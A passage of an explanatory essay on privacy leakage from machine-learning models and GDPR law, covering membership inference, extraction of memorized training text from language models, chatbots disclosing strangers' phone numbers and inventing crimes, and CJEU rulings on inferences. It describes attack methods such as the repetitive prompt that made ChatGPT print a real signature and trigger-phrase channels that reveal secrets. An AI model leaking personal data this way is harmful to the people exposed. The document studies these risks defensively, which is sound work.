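| Tiny ImageNet | 101 kinds of object | 96% of parameters | 7.7% | 37.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Same images, broader labels | Last layer | 5.7% | 15.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Last layer | 2.0% | 15.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Pet breeds | Everything | 0.5% | 15.6% |

The trace weakens as the new task moves further from the old one and as developers retrain more of the model, but it rarely disappears. This fits Feldman and Zhang's finding that most memorization happens in the earlier layers. The attack also worked on a public language model pretrained on Wikipedia text, which the team had fine-tuned to sort articles by topic. It identified up to 3.4% of the pretraining passages at the same false positive rate.

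Fine-tuning with differential privacy did little to protect people in the pretraining data. With ε = 0.5 during fine-tuning, the attack still identified 3.3% of pretraining members on the task with broader labels. People who appear in both datasets are less protected than the stated ε suggests. At ε = 0.5, an attack should identify at most about 0.16% of members at this false positive rate, but this one identified 2.5% of those in both datasets. A lender could truthfully say that it fine-tuned its model with strong privacy and still expose a borrower whose record the data company had used in pretraining.

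In all of these tests, the tester submits the target's own record. The results show that a trace can remain when the task changes, but not whether a tester could find it in answers about strangers.

### Explanations that show past cases

A lender could also disclose Alice to Bob deliberately, by explaining his score with examples. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, studied a method that picks the training records with the most influence on a prediction. For Bob's prediction, the influence of Alice's record is

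I = (loss on Bob without Alice's record) − (loss on Bob with it)

The method computes this value for every training member and shows the user the *k* records with the largest values, positive or negative. The lender thus runs the with-and-without comparison itself and publishes the result. The observer needs no shadow models and makes no false positive errors, because every record he sees was in the training data.

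The team tested the method on logistic regression models, each trained on 2,000 census or hospital records, with *k* = 5. Submitting a training member's own record returned that same record for 21% of the people in the census data and 63% of the hospital patients.

Some records also appeared in explanations for many other people. On average over ten training sets, the most frequent census record appeared in explanations for 391 of the 2,000 training members, and the most frequent hospital record in explanations for 287. About 1,570 of the census records appeared in none. The team attributes this pattern to a few peculiar records, often mislabeled ones near the border between classes, that influence predictions almost everywhere.

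Explanations for real people outside the training data also exposed a significant part of the training data. Further queries then kept returning the same records, so the gains leveled off. Invented queries, designed to avoid the records already found, recovered about 92 census records and 81 hospital records.

Small groups were often, but not always, more exposed. When the method showed only the most influential record, that record was the patient's own for 61% of hospital patients under ten, compared with 33% of all patients. In the census data, people of Asian or Pacific Islander origin were about twice as exposed as average, while Black people were slightly less exposed. The team finds this troubling because people often demand explanations to protect minorities from biased decisions.

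A careful lender would not print a past borrower's file, and it could leave out names or show a typical case instead. But removing names gives weak protection to a borrower whose other details are unique, such as the only beekeeper in the data.

Most explanations do not contain training records. Some list the facts that mattered most, and others, called counterfactuals, describe what would have changed the outcome, such as €2,000 less debt. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, nine of them on membership inference. It concludes that no type of explanation is always unsafe. In one of those studies, on home-equity credit data, an attack using the distance between an applicant and the counterfactual identified 5.1% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. Several tests on census and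 diabetes data gave results close to guessing.

Those attacks again submit the target's own record, but counterfactuals can also help an attacker indirectly because they show where the model's decision changes. In another study from the review, a tester combined predictions with counterfactuals and, with only 1,000 queries, built a copy that agreed with a census model about 93% of the time. The tester could then query the copy about anyone.

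### Recent work on records about people

The newest evidence on tables of personal data concerns models that read private rows as examples, the type that *TabPATE* examined. Developers pretrain these models on millions of simulated tables, so the private data are used only as examples. A lender could give such a model the records of 1,000 past borrowers and immediately get a score for Bob, without training a model itself.

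*TabPATE* used data on German credit applicants, blood donors and diabetes patients, along with two datasets that are not about people. The LiRA attack identified 9.9% of the example rows at a false positive rate of 1%, and 75.4% if the attacker could also add rows. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues, 2026) examined individual patients in a dataset on health risks in pregnancy. For the most exposed patient, the attack was right nearly 100% of the time against two leading models. It was much less accurate, and closer to guessing, against the team's own model, which adds noise to a summary of the example rows.

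Both teams submitted the suspected member's own record, so neither result shows what an observer could learn from a stranger's score. No one appears to have published a replication of the attack by Jagielski and colleagues that uses only answers about other records, and little or no work from 2025 or 2026 tries to detect one person in a table from predictions about others. Models that read example rows would be good to test because a stranger's score comes directly from those rows. A tester could remove Alice's row and rescore every applicant without retraining.

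## When a language model's answer about one person contains another's data

Suppose the lender replaces its scoring model with a chatbot it trained on past loan files, and a loan officer asks about Bob. Alice's record could only shift Bob's score slightly, but the chatbot's written answer about him could include her name, her phone number and the date she defaulted.

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the prompt and the text so far. Software then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability that a prompt *p* leads to a particular text *y*, made of the tokens y₁ to yₖ, is the product of the probabilities at each step:

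q(y | p) = q(y₁ | p) × q(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × q(yₖ | p, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

Training raises these probabilities for passages in the training data, much as training on Alice's row lowered her loss. If her phone number takes ten tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, the model produces the full number in about one in 1,000 answers. At 0.9 per token, it does so in about a third of answers.

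*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) estimates that RedPajama, an open collection of text for training language models, contains 70.2 million phone numbers.

### The first extraction studies

Extraction means getting a model to output a passage that it memorized from its training data. In 2021 a team led by Nicholas Carlini, who also led the work on LiRA, extracted passages word for word from OpenAI's GPT-2. A 2023 study by Carlini and others found that memorization grew with model size, the number of copies of a passage in the training data and the amount of the original text in the prompt.

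Also in 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues showed that a commercial chatbot could leak in the same way. As 404 Media reported, they gave ChatGPT a meaningless, repetitive task, and after many repetitions it printed a real company founder's email signature, including a cell phone number. The prompt had not mentioned anyone.

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a more systematic count. The test gave GPT-J-6B, an open model, 5,000 prompts containing only a blank email header. Over three runs, the replies contained an average of 374 different addresses from the emails of the energy company Enron, which were in the model's training data. The count included only addresses that appear in those emails, because a model writing an email almost always produces something that looks like an address.

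### Telling recall from a good guess

Even when a model gives someone's real email address, it may have guessed it. If everyone at Alice's employer has an address of the form firstname.lastname, the model can write hers correctly without having trained on it. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) warns that such predictable addresses can distort measurements of memorization, and mostly avoids them in its artificial training data.

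*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) accounts for guessing by comparing how readily a model produces a training passage with how readily it produces similar passages it never trained on. This replaces the comparison between models trained with and without the passage, since few people can afford to retrain a large language model without one passage.

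One earlier method counted a text as extracted if a specially chosen prompt, shorter than the text itself, made the model output it. With this method, Cooper and colleagues got Meta's Llama 2 to output both a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a sentence that the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model's training had ended. The model can't have memorized Brunson's sentence, so the method's success with Gretzky's line is no evidence that the model memorized that line.

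For a passage in Alice's file, the test works like this:

1. The tester collects *N* passages of the same kind and length that were not in the training data, even as near-copies.
2. She computes the probability *q* that the model gives each of them, and the one it gives Alice's passage, after the text that comes before it.
3. She calculates p̂ = (1 + *m*) / (*N* + 1), where *m* is the number of comparison passages that score at least as high as Alice's.
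4. She concludes that the model memorized Alice's passage only if p̂ is no higher than a false positive rate she chose in advance.

With 999 comparison passages, four of which score as high as Alice's, p̂ is 0.005. With only 99 passages, p̂ cannot fall below 0.01. A high p̂ does not show that the model won't reveal Alice's passage, because a different prompt might still elicit it.

Cooper and colleagues ran this test on OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data are public. They used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the end of its training and 5,000 from articles dated after it. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued the text exactly. For ten-token continuations, it succeeded on 7.54% of the training passages, and the test's false positive rate was 1.84%. The model could therefore have predicted about a quarter of the apparent extractions without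 having memorized them. For 50-token continuations, the success rate was 0.74% and the false positive rate was 0.04%, but the false positives came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

This problem affects most facts about Alice because they are short. But a phone number is much harder to predict than ten tokens of ordinary prose, and a fair test compares Alice's number with others in the same format.

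The same team tested whole books on Llama 3.1 70B. They paired each book from the training data with a newer one by the same author, which they used to set the probability above which a passage counted as memorized. The model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and almost nothing of another thriller, *Killer Instinct*. But the cutoffs were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, so a passage could count as memorized even if the model would practically never write it. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance of seeing the passage at least once takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

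Cooper and colleagues count a passage as **extractable memorization** if the model gives it a higher probability than matched passages it never trained on and would almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* qualified word for word, and 18.7% qualified when up to five tokens could differ.

The realistic number of attempts depends on how many people are asking. If the lender's chatbot includes Alice's phone number in one answer out of 100,000, a single attacker needs about 300,000 attempts to be 95% sure of seeing it. But if a million customers each ask one question, about ten of them will see it without trying to.

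### Membership tests on language models

A tester can also check whether a passage was in the training data without trying to make the model write it. LiRA can do this, but training its shadow models takes a lot of compute when the target is a language model. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA on language models in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 50 million web texts each, and used 128 shadow models per attack.

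When the models went through their data once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70, where 0.5 is random guessing. The AUC did not consistently rise with model size. Going through the data ten times raised one model's AUC from 0.57 to 0.80. Long passages and those that came late in training were easier to detect.

These figures may be too low because Hayes and colleagues summarized each passage with one number, its overall loss. Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025) note in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* that each token's loss depends on the tokens before it, so a single total loses information. When they modeled the token losses together, LiRA identified up to 87.5 times as many members at a false positive rate of 0.01%. They tested a small network trained from scratch and a language model they had fine-tuned, so it is unclear how much their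 method would help in the larger experiment by Hayes and colleagues.

Customers of a commercial chatbot usually see only the text it generates. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) present a test that requires no other access to the model. The tester gives the model the first half of a passage, asks for 50 or 100 continuations and measures how much of the real second half reappears in them as runs of consecutive words. The table shows the test's AUC for three sets of passages.

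| Model | Famous books against books from after 2023 | Wikipedia articles from before 2017 against new articles from 2024 | Old against new versions of the same Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | not tested | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| LLaMA 65B | not tested | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The result for books is strong, but famous books have many copies online, and the lender has only one file on Alice. The two Wikipedia columns suggest that part of the success with the GPT-4 models came from the passages' dates. A model can continue an article about an old subject better than an article about an event it has no data on, even if it memorized neither. The last column is also unreliable because a new version may be a near-copy of an old one that was in the training data. All four models are now several generations old.

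Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2025), in *EL-MIA*, tested single details. Their attacker has a sentence from the training data with one item missing, such as the name in "____ works at the Enron Corp.", and wants to know whether a candidate name fills the gap. For a candidate *e* and the incomplete sentence *S*, the score is

log P(e | S) − log [ (1/N) × Σ P(e′ᵢ | S) ]

where e′₁ to e′_N are other plausible names and N was 5. A name that is common everywhere gets a high probability but not a high score, because the alternatives are common too. The best version of the attack also measured how well the model predicted the words after the gap.

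The team trained open models further on texts written to resemble real messages full of personal details. After one pass through those texts, the best attack on a one-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.52 to 0.53 for four older methods. Its AUC was still 0.61 when the wrong names came from elsewhere in the same training texts. The model had therefore learned to link the right name to its sentence, not just which names appeared in the texts.

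The practical threat from this attack is still small. At a false positive rate of 5%, it identified 11% of the true details. An attacker testing 1,000 candidate names, only one of them correct, would wrongly flag about 50 and usually miss the correct one.

### Why one audit is not enough

Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 passages that LiRA most confidently labeled as training data and estimated how hard it would be to extract the 713 that really were. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. They found no correlation between how detectable a passage was and how extractable it was.

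Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove that memorization and extraction can each occur entirely without the other. They measure memorization by the with-and-without comparison, and they define extraction as someone who doesn't know the secret obtaining it within a limited number of guesses.

A model can memorize a secret that nobody can extract. Suppose the secret is a code of four tokens, and at each step the model gives equal probability to four tokens, including the correct one. A model that never trained on the code would spread its probability over thousands of tokens, so anyone who already knows the code can easily detect the difference. Someone who doesn't know it faces 4⁴, or 256, equally likely codes. When Che and colleagues trained a real language model on data with this structure, a test based on loss detected every secret, but 16 guesses per trial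 recovered the secret in only one of 16 trials, about the rate expected by chance. A tester might similarly be able to show that Alice's file was in the training data without learning what it says.

For the opposite case, the team fine-tuned two open models on texts that linked an unusual phrase to a secret, and left out the secret's own document. The phrase made the models produce the secret in at least 98% of attempts, while the beginning of the document never did. At a false positive rate of 5%, the strongest standard membership test caught only 8 to 23% of secrets one or two tokens long, but at least 94% of those with 16 tokens. In an extreme version, the team put a lookup table that responded only to the phrase in front of an unchanged model, and LiRA did no better than guessing.

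An honest lender would not build a model that reveals secrets only when given a certain phrase, and an outsider who can only add documents to the training data could not fully reproduce this behavior. But Che and colleagues count Nasr's attack on ChatGPT as a real example of a hidden channel, because ChatGPT revealed the training text only when given a strange prompt.

None of the audits the team compared caught every planted leak. A lender that finds its chatbot won't complete Alice's file from the first line has ruled out only one way of extracting it. The lender would also need to run a membership test and try a range of other prompts, and even these would not rule out every leak.

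Audits can also err in the other direction, because some secrets are easy to guess. In a model fine-tuned with differential privacy at ε = 4, guessing alone reproduced 32.1% of the planted secrets that were easier to guess than about one in 545, and none of the 39 harder ones. Recovering an easy secret therefore says nothing about the model. For someone with a single guess, Che and colleagues show that differential privacy limits the chance of success to

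P(extraction) ≤ e^ε × κ

where κ is the chance of guessing the secret without the model. At ε = 8, which hardly protects Alice against membership inference, the limit for a random seven-digit phone number is 0.03%. For the question of whether she defaulted, the formula gives no protection, since κ is at least 50%.

The limit weakens quickly when personal data is repeated. If Alice's number is in two of the lender's files, the factor becomes e^16 and the limit rises to 89%. When Che and colleagues fine-tuned a model without differential privacy, a planted secret's memorization score was 0.007 with one copy, 0.178 with four and 0.552 with eight. Alice is much safer if her details appear once than if the lender copied them into every email about her loan.

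### Guessing a stranger's traits from his writing

Language models can also reveal things about Bob that he never stated. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave models the posts of Reddit users and asked them to infer traits such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time. In one of their examples, a writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn", an unusual traffic maneuver, and the model infers that he lives in Melbourne.

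This threatens the writer's privacy, but the inference rests on a population pattern, like the one from smoking to cancer. Many people have written about hook turns in Melbourne. Alice's posts might matter if she were almost the only person to have written about some local custom, just as her loan mattered when she was the only beekeeper.

Some of the accuracy could also come from recall, since Reddit is a common source of training data and the model may have trained on the writer's own posts. Comparing accuracy on writers inside and outside the training data, as Fredrikson and colleagues did with the warfarin patients, would show how much recall contributes.

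### Answers that give out the wrong person's details

Chatbots have put one person's details into answers about something else. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* described a Spanish engineer who received at least eight calls or messages in three months that were meant for pharmacies and other businesses. Gemini and ChatGPT had both given customers his private number. Monitor's *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke* (2026), a Slovenian reprint of an article from MIT Technology Review, describes a Reddit user who blamed Google's AI for about a month of calls from strangers looking for a lawyer, a designer or a locksmith.

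It is hard to say whether these are leaks from training data. The model may have memorized the number, found it in a live web search or made up digits that happen to be someone's number. Chance is unlikely in the Spanish case, because two companies' models gave out the same number. A shared source, such as a web page with a mistake, would explain that better, but the models could have picked it up through training or search.

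The journalist Matt Novak had the same difficulty when he asked ChatGPT for his own number. It gave him one he had used for many years, apparently from a PDF of a records request he made in 2016. It also gave his former address. Comparing models trained with and without the data would settle such cases, but outsiders can't do this with a commercial model.

Controlled experiments on this are scarce. The prompts that drew addresses from GPT-J and a signature from ChatGPT were not about any person. Two other studies come closer, but they tested secrets in the model's prompt, not in its training data. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models wrote stories with a secret in their prompt, and a second model tried to guess the secret from the story. Claude Opus 4.6 guessed correctly for 87% of the stories by DeepSeek's model, compared with about 50% by chance. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion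 parameters leaked nothing detectable. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that models that refused to reveal a private value still leaked it through their other text. These results matter to Alice if the lender pastes her file into the prompt as an example for judging Bob.

A judgment could also contain Alice's data without repeating any of her file. *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data* (2024) includes a test in which the training text links a fictional woman's birth to New Year. The correct answer to a question about her birthday is 1 January, a date that does not appear in the text. A search for copied passages would miss both this answer and a warning about beekeepers based on Alice's default.

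The evidence on language models therefore covers the reproduction of text far better than judgments. Long and colleagues and Jagielski and colleagues used models' numerical scores for other people or things to detect which records were in the training data. No one appears to have published the equivalent test for written assessments, which would compare what a language model writes about strangers after training with and without one person's record.

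## Whose personal data a judgment is

Suppose Alice learns that the lender trained its model on her loan, and that her default raised the predicted risk of other beekeepers. She asks the lender for every score that her record affected, including Bob's. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their own personal data, such as the right to get a copy and to have errors corrected. Alice can use these rights to see Bob's score only if it is her personal data as well as his.

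The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The lender can identify both Alice and Bob, so the main difficulty is deciding what information counts as "relating to" each of them.

### Content, purpose and effect

In the leading case, Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed the same open-book exam four times and in 2010 asked the accountancy institute for all the personal data it held on him. The institute sent him 17 documents but withheld his exam script, saying it contained no personal data. The Irish data protection commissioner agreed, and Nowak lost in three courts before the Irish Supreme Court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

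In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU ruled in Nowak's favor. It held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. Nowak's exam answers were linked to him in all three ways, because their content showed what he knew and how he reasoned, the institute collected them to evaluate his abilities, and the result could decide whether he entered the profession. The examiner's comments were also Nowak's personal data, because the definition covers opinions and assessments as well as facts.

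Bob's score easily meets the same test. It describes him, the lender calculates it to evaluate him, and it may cost him a loan. The score could also be Alice's personal data, because the CJEU held that the same information can be the personal data of several people. The comments on Nowak's script, for example, also related to the examiner who wrote them.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, explains the three links in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The value of a house is information about a building, but it relates to the owner if officials use it to set her taxes. A taxi company may track its cars only to plan better routes, but the data also show when each driver takes a break. A link by effect requires a concrete possibility that someone will treat the person differently as a result.

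The draft also covers figures about groups, which may relate to one member if someone could use a known technique to extract information about that member, even if the link isn't obvious at first. Many credit scores are partly group figures, so this passage is the most likely to help Alice.

### The rulings on inferences

The CJEU has not always treated assessments of a person as that person's data. In *Joined Cases C‑141/12 and C‑372/12* (2014), known as *YS*, people who had applied for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the internal memos in which officials explained their draft decisions. The CJEU held that the facts about an applicant in such a memo, such as name, nationality and religion, were personal data, but that the legal analysis was not. In a passage that Bloomberg Law quotes, the court called the analysis at most "information about the assessment and application" of the law.

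The candidate in *Nowak* won, although an examiner's assessment of a candidate looks much like an official's assessment of an applicant. The CJEU contrasted the case with *YS* and emphasized what a candidate could check. The institute might have mixed up two scripts or lost some pages, and Nowak could discover this only by seeing his own script. In *YS*, the court had found that an applicant couldn't check a legal analysis for accuracy in this way.

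These two rulings leave room for argument about credit scores. Bob's score resembles the examiner's comments because it evaluates one person from his own answers. The lender's general formula is more like the exam questions, which the CJEU said were not Nowak's personal data.

The CJEU dealt with sensitive inferences in a later case, *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022). Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the names of partners. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but readers can deduce both people's sexual orientation from it. The court held that publishing such names counts as processing sensitive data, which the GDPR prohibits unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

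The CJEU did not say how reliable the deduction must be. That matters for lenders, because nearly every loan file contains a name and an address. The census researchers predicted voters' race from the same two facts and were usually right. If a deduction that reliable is enough, almost every loan file in a similar place would be sensitive data.

In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if a low score leads banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The agency had argued that it only supplied information and the banks made the lending decisions. Under that reading, applicants could be left without an explanation of their score, because the agency would not have to give one and the bank usually doesn't know how the agency calculated it.

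The GDPR prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether Germany's law on scoring was a valid authorization. The CJEU did not need to decide separately whether a score is personal data, because scoring counts as profiling, which the GDPR defines as using personal data to evaluate someone.

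SCHUFA also left open how much the scored person may learn about the calculation, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes. The CJEU answered that question in 2025, after an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-203/22* (2025), the customer must get an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data, according to the judgment as quoted by datenschutz notizen.

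A company may object that an explanation would expose a trade secret. It must then take the matter to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025). The EU court's ruling prescribes the same procedure when an explanation contains other people's personal data, and the outcome depends on the case.

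All of these claims came from the people who had been judged. The CJEU has not yet ruled on a claim by someone like Alice, whose past behavior helped produce a judgment about somebody else.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Classifying a score as personal data may help even Bob less than it seems. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, a 2019 law review article, Wachter and Mittelstadt call inferences "economy class" personal data. They argue that the GDPR gives people some control over the data used in a calculation but very little over the result. Bob can make the lender correct a wrong income figure, but he cannot easily correct a predicted 20% risk of default, because nobody can show that a prediction is false when it is made. The right to take one's data to another company also excludes scores, since it covers only data that people provide or that a company observes.

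Wachter and Mittelstadt think this follows from the CJEU's rulings. In their reading, the court treats data protection law as a way to check the data and whether its use is lawful, and expects anyone who disputes the evaluation itself to rely on the law of the field concerned. In *Nowak*, for example, the court said that a candidate can't use the right of correction to change wrong answers, since the mistakes accurately show what he knew.

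They propose a new right for "high-risk" inferences. These are inferences that invade privacy, damage a reputation, or are hard to verify but used in important decisions, as credit scores are. Before drawing such inferences, an organization would have to explain:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision it will be used in;
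3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable.

The third requirement would help both Bob and Alice. The lender predicts a 20% risk because one of five beekeepers defaulted, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate among beekeepers runs from under 1% to about 72%. A lender that had to defend this figure would probably stop using it and judge Bob by a larger group, so Alice's default would have much less effect on his score. A reliability rule would therefore reduce leakage in small groups, although Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed it to protect the people being judged.

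The proposal faces serious objections. A lender has good reason to look beyond what applicants say about themselves, and Wachter and Mittelstadt quote the American judge Richard Posner, who wrote that others have a legitimate interest in exposing people who misrepresent their character. They also accept that lawmakers would have to balance the right against trade secrets, freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. Companies might also treat the advance explanation as a form to fill in once and then ignore.

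The law already gives some protection to people judged by automated systems. German law allows lenders to use a credit score only if the underlying data are demonstrably relevant under a recognized statistical method. In the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that any national law authorizing automated decisions must require appropriate statistical procedures. Since 2019, the court has also extended protection to sensitive information inferred indirectly and given people subject to automated decisions a right to a real explanation.

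These rulings do not amount to the proposed right. Bob gets his explanation after he asks for it. The lender need not publicly defend its choice of data beforehand, though the GDPR limits it to data relevant to its purpose. The rules on automated decisions also cover only solely automated ones, and at most of the banks the ECB met, a person makes the final decision. For a bank that calculates its own scores, it is still unclear how closely that person must follow the score before the rules apply.

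### When Bob's score relates to Alice

The three links don't depend on how much Alice's record changed Bob's score. Her record could reverse the model's prediction about him, as one person's record did for a stranger in Black and Fredrikson's experiment, without the prediction revealing anything about her or relating to her in the legal sense.

Bob's score is usually not linked to Alice by purpose, because the lender calculates it to evaluate Bob. In *Nowak*, the CJEU contrasted an exam, which measures one person's performance, with a representative survey, which collects information independent of any one respondent. The lender uses Alice's record much like a survey response. The score is usually not linked to her by effect either, since a decision about Bob's loan changes nothing for her.

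The remaining question is content, and the answer depends on what someone could work out about her. The table applies the EDPB's draft to five situations from earlier sections. The last column is a prediction, since no court has decided such a case.

| What the lender's system produces | Who could learn about Alice from it | Is it probably her personal data? |
|---|---|---|
| A rounded score based on 4,001 office workers, including her | Nobody | No |
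| The same score, unrounded | Someone who knows how the other 4,000 loans ended | Almost never |
| A score based on five beekeepers, including her | Someone who knows that the other four repaid | Possibly |
| Thousands of strangers' scores | A customer with her record, similar data and shadow models | Possibly, for the scores taken together |
| A chatbot's answer about Bob that includes her name and phone number | Any reader | Yes |

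Of the scores, Bob's in the beekeeper example is most plausibly Alice's personal data too, because a neighbor who knows the other four beekeepers could infer from it that Alice defaulted. Wachter and Mittelstadt describe a similar example from the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor. A child's drawing of her family shows her mood toward them, but it is also her parents' personal data because people can infer something about the parents' behavior from it.

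The person must also be identifiable by means that someone is reasonably likely to use. For data to count as anonymous under the EDPB's draft, the chance of identification need not be zero, but it must be insignificant in practice, given the cost, time and extra information needed. The people to consider may include neighbors, colleagues and dishonest employees. A beekeepers' association with five borrowing members might well include someone who knows how the other four loans ended, but anyone outside the lender is very unlikely to know the outcomes of 4,000 office workers' loans.

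The lender knows all 10,000 past borrowers and could calculate Alice's effect on any score. Data can be personal for one holder and not for another, as the CJEU confirmed in *EDPS v SRB*. On a very broad reading, every score would then be the personal data of all 10,000 borrowers. But the lender would learn nothing new about Alice from the calculation, and the contrast with surveys in *Nowak* suggests that the CJEU would not adopt that reading.

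The fourth row is the most uncertain. The attack by Jagielski and colleagues that used only answers about other records did better than guessing but was still wrong in many cases. The EDPB would consider whether its results are precise and reliable enough for someone to single a person out and treat her differently, and how much effort the attack takes. Most people would find that effort disproportionate, but a data company that supplied the lender with its applications might not.

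A result that would reveal something sensitive would receive stronger protection. Suppose someone could detect from a clinic's predictions about other patients that Alice's record was in its HIV data. By the reasoning in the Lithuanian case, the predictions would indirectly reveal her diagnosis. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about membership inference in hospital data, and holds that an inference about someone's health can do legal harm without repeating any record.

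### Could Alice see Bob's score?

Even if Bob's score is partly Alice's data, the GDPR limits her right to a copy, which must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others. The CJEU let Nowak see the examiner's comments although they were also the examiner's data, so a request doesn't fail just because the data are also someone else's. But those comments were about Nowak's own performance, whereas Bob's score would give Alice information about a stranger's finances.

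The lender could disclose less by sending her the row it holds on her, confirming that it used the row for training, and describing in general terms how the row affected the model. It might even tell her how many scores changed noticeably, without naming anyone.

This works well in large groups, where her record hardly matters, but in a small group it may identify Bob. If the lender tells Alice that her record raised one beekeeper's predicted risk by 20 points, and she knows that Bob is the only beekeeper who applied this year, she has learned his score. The smaller the group, the more likely Bob's score is to relate to Alice, and the harder it is to show it to her without exposing him.

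Conversely, if Bob asks for an explanation, an honest one such as "One of our five beekeepers defaulted" could expose Alice. The lender could instead tell him that it has little data on people in his job and that this raised his predicted risk. If Bob considers that inadequate, the procedure from the Dun & Bradstreet case lets an authority or court look at the details without showing them to him.

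An error in Alice's record is harder to deal with. Suppose the lender recorded a default when she had repaid. Alice can have her row corrected, but this alone does not change the model or the score Bob has already received. Bob has a strong interest in the correction but no right to demand it, because the row is not about him. He might never learn of the error.

### False statements about real people

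A chatbot can also make a false statement about Bob. In March 2025, the privacy organization noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority about OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The chatbot had stated that a Norwegian man, whom it named in full, had murdered two of his children and gone to prison. None of this had happened, but the answer included details that resembled his real life. noyb argued that OpenAI had violated the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. By October 2026, Ireland's data protection authority was handling the complaint.

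In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, an article from that month, Jansen and Per Meyerdierks ask whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data at all, a question that comes before accuracy. They argue that it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. A request for a crime novel with Bob as the murderer would produce fiction, but a request for information about Bob should produce facts, and readers will take the answer as factual.

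The law clearly supports the first half of this argument. The Article 29 Working Party wrote in 2007 that information can be personal data even if it is false or unproven. In December 2025, the CJEU decided a case against Russmedia, whose Romanian online marketplace had carried an advertisement making false claims about a woman. According to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2025), the advertisement implied things about her sex life, and the court classed these as sensitive data whether or not they were true. The court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), adds that such operators must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them.

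A person wrote that advertisement, whereas a model generated the claim about the Norwegian man. This should make no difference to whether the claim is about him, but it does affect the remedy. Jansen and Meyerdierks point out that such errors are new content, not copies of false training data. OpenAI may therefore have no faulty record to correct.

The second half of the argument is more doubtful. A user could copy an invented story about Bob from the chat and pass it on as news, and Bob could lose his job over it. Under *Nowak*, information relates to a person if its effect links it to them. A better rule might also consider how likely readers are to take the text for fact outside the conversation.

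OpenAI could argue that a chatbot's purpose is to write plausible text, not to state facts. This argument has some legal basis, because under *Nowak* the accuracy of data depends on the purpose for which they were collected, but it is weak when the user has asked who a person is. Under the same test, a credit score that predicts a 20% risk of default doesn't become inaccurate because Bob repays, but it is inaccurate if the lender calculated it from another applicant's file.

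A false statement about one person can contain a true detail about another. If the lender's chatbot writes that Bob defaulted in 2023, when it was Alice who defaulted, the sentence is inaccurate personal data about Bob. It is also Alice's personal data only if a reader could connect it to her, and few readers could.

### California's approach

The California Consumer Privacy Act treats an inference as personal information if a business draws it from other personal information to build a profile of a consumer, including his behavior or abilities. The state's attorney general concluded in a 2022 opinion that consumers have a right to see the inferences a business has generated about them internally, though not its trade secrets. Where the Act applies, Bob would not need a ruling like *Nowak* to show that a profile of him is his personal information.

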